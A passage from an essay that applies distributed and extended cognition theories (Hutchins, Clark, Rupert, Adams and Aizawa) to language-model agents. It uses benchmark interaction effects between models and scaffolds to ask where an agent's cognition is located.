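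Each combination ran only once, so the 0.4-point drop could easily be chance, but a 39-point gap across 274 tasks is much harder to explain that way. When Yao and colleagues compared pairs of Qwen runs, they found problems with choosing tools and with resuming work after the agent regained access to what it needed.

They measure how well a model and scaffold suit each other with this formula:

interaction = pair's score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

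For Qwen in Goose, the published scores give

25.9 − 52.8 − 62.5 + 65.0 = −24.4

Qwen and Goose together scored about 24 points below what their separate averages would predict. The shortfall comes from the combination, since neither did nearly as badly in most other pairings.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, applied the same idea to 107 medical tasks. They ran five models in five scaffolds, three times each, and divided the variation in scores into four parts:

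total = model + scaffold + interaction + variation between reruns

The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The researchers call this the scaffold's share, but the interaction depends equally on the model, so it could just as well be included in a "model's share". Both shares would be correct as defined, but adding them would count the interaction twice.

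How much scores vary with a component also doesn't show how much of the computation it does. If every scaffold in an experiment had the same calculator, the calculator would explain none of the variation between scaffolds, even if every correct answer depended on it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that scores varied 5.2 times as widely between models as between scaffolds. This is useful for someone deciding which to upgrade first, but it doesn't mean that models do 5.2 times as much of the computation.

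### Where the interaction thins out

Hutchins also decides what belongs to a system by placing its boundary where the density of interaction among media drops steeply. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) writes that a system may have one centre, several or none, depending on how densely information flows through its parts. He also suggests that intelligent systems have a fractal structure, with dense regions joined by sparser connections at every scale.

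Route B has one dense region inside the model and another inside Python, which processes 10,000 rows. The model sends Python only about 110 tokens of code and gets back about 130 tokens of output. The steepest drop is between the two regions, so by the criterion they seem to be two systems.

In route A, 200,000 tokens of invoices enter the context window once, and nothing goes back to the file. After that, all the dense interaction is among the tokens the model is processing, so the criterion identifies one system, the model and its context. It doesn't put the boundary around the whole scaffold in either route.

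Blomberg found the same difficulty in Hutchins's own example. The telephone circuit on the ship is a narrow, well-defined connection inside the navigation team. If a boundary falls wherever the flow of information is narrow, the observers and the plotter belong to different systems.

Hutchins could answer that density is relative. The model and Python exchange more with each other than either does with the user, who sends one request and receives one answer, so on a larger scale the two stand out as a unit. This answer is more convincing for a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls than for route B, where the exchange with Python is short. But it also means, as Hutchins accepts, that the analyst has to choose a scale before using the criterion to draw a boundary.

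The amount of traffic is also a poor guide to what a part contributes. Of Liu and Han's three scaffolds, Claude Code sends the model the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least. Their success rates, averaged over four models on the larger set of tasks, differed by 0.2 points.

Blomberg reports that the philosopher Andy Clark, who helped develop the idea of the extended mind, rejects bandwidth as the criterion. Clark cares more about whether learning has shaped a person's inner processes to rely on outside information being available. This criterion could distinguish two models that use the same tool through the same narrow connection.

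Language models show some evidence of such shaping. When Lin and Xu trained a model to use its interpreter earlier, it first used code about 1,000 tokens into its response, instead of about 4,000. It also ran code an average of 3.3 times per problem, up from 1.3, while its accuracy stayed about the same. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied much less. By Clark's standard, a scaffold may be more closely integrated with a model trained in it than with one that has only just started using it.

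### Whether a located computation is cognition

Distributed cognition combines several claims that Blomberg separates. Three of them matter here:

- **Computation:** people and their instruments can form a computational system, and cognitive science should study that system as a unit.
- **Extension:** a cognitive process can include things outside the skin and skull as parts.
- **Agency:** such a system can itself remember, perceive or reason.

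A trace supports only the first half of the computation claim. Someone can accept that Python added the invoices and still deny that the addition was part of anyone's thinking.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa take this position on Hutchins's work. According to Blomberg, they regard it as a theory of "naturally occurring computation" and hold that cognition has a distinguishing mark that only brain processes happen to have. This view excludes an agent's model as well as Python, unless someone can show that the model's processing has the mark too. People who are drawn to the view because they think the model does the thinking and its tools are accessories would need to show that.

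Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that a process can depend on something that isn't part of it. To understand Nazi Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian needs to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Rupert contrasts extended cognition with embedded cognition, in which thinking relies heavily on the environment but doesn't extend into it. If both explain the evidence equally well, he prefers the embedded account because it requires less revision of existing theory.

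The interpreter experiments fit both the description of a model that uses Python and that of a combined system of model and Python that solves problems, because a researcher would expect the same results from removing the interpreter under either description. Rupert's objection is weaker against the narrower claim about computation, because the addition in Python produced the total and was not just a background condition for it.

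Rupert mostly sets aside groups such as a ship's crew. He allows that they may act as computational systems "of a sort", but says that whether this computation underlies mental states is a separate question. In later work that Blomberg discusses, Rupert argues that a group would need mental representations of its own, beyond the shared symbols that prompt thoughts in its members. The same objection could apply to the printed total in an agent's context, since its meaning comes from the conventions of accounting.

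Hollan and colleagues could reply with their principle that whether a process is cognitive depends on its function, not its location. If mentally adding the invoices would be cognitive, addition in Python that plays the same role should be too. But Adams and Aizawa deny that playing the same role is enough, so this reply assumes the point in dispute.

Hutchins's later description of the approach makes this problem less damaging but also weakens the reply. He calls distributed cognition a perspective that makes no empirical claims, so no experiment could prove or disprove it, although researchers can test particular hypotheses within it. On this view, describing a scaffold as a cognitive system is a decision about how to study it.

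Blomberg tentatively suggests that supporting the agency claim might take a system that computes with representations none of its members has individually. Route B meets this condition, because Python selects the overdue invoices by creating 10,000 true-or-false marks that neither the user nor the model sees. But an accountant's spreadsheet may have hidden columns that work the same way, and few people would regard the accountant and the spreadsheet together as another agent. The condition therefore seems too weak on its own.

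In a 2026 review, Zhou and colleagues make the broader claim that a language agent's agency isn't in the model alone but emerges from the coupling between the model and the environment that organises its work. This is well supported as engineering advice, at least for some combinations of model and environment, because changing the tools or how context is managed can change what an agent achieves. Zhou and colleagues don't commit to the claim in Blomberg's sense of agency, and supporting that version would take more than evidence that scores change with the scaffold.

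Zhou and colleagues also recognise that a higher score doesn't show which part of an agent produced the improvement. They suggest, among other things, keeping the scaffold fixed and changing the model to measure how much of the capability is in the scaffold and how much is in the weights. Scores from Yao and colleagues show why the results would be hard to interpret. Replacing Qwen with GLM adds 4.4 points in OpenCode, which makes the scaffold look responsible for nearly everything, but the same replacement adds 44.0 points in Goose.
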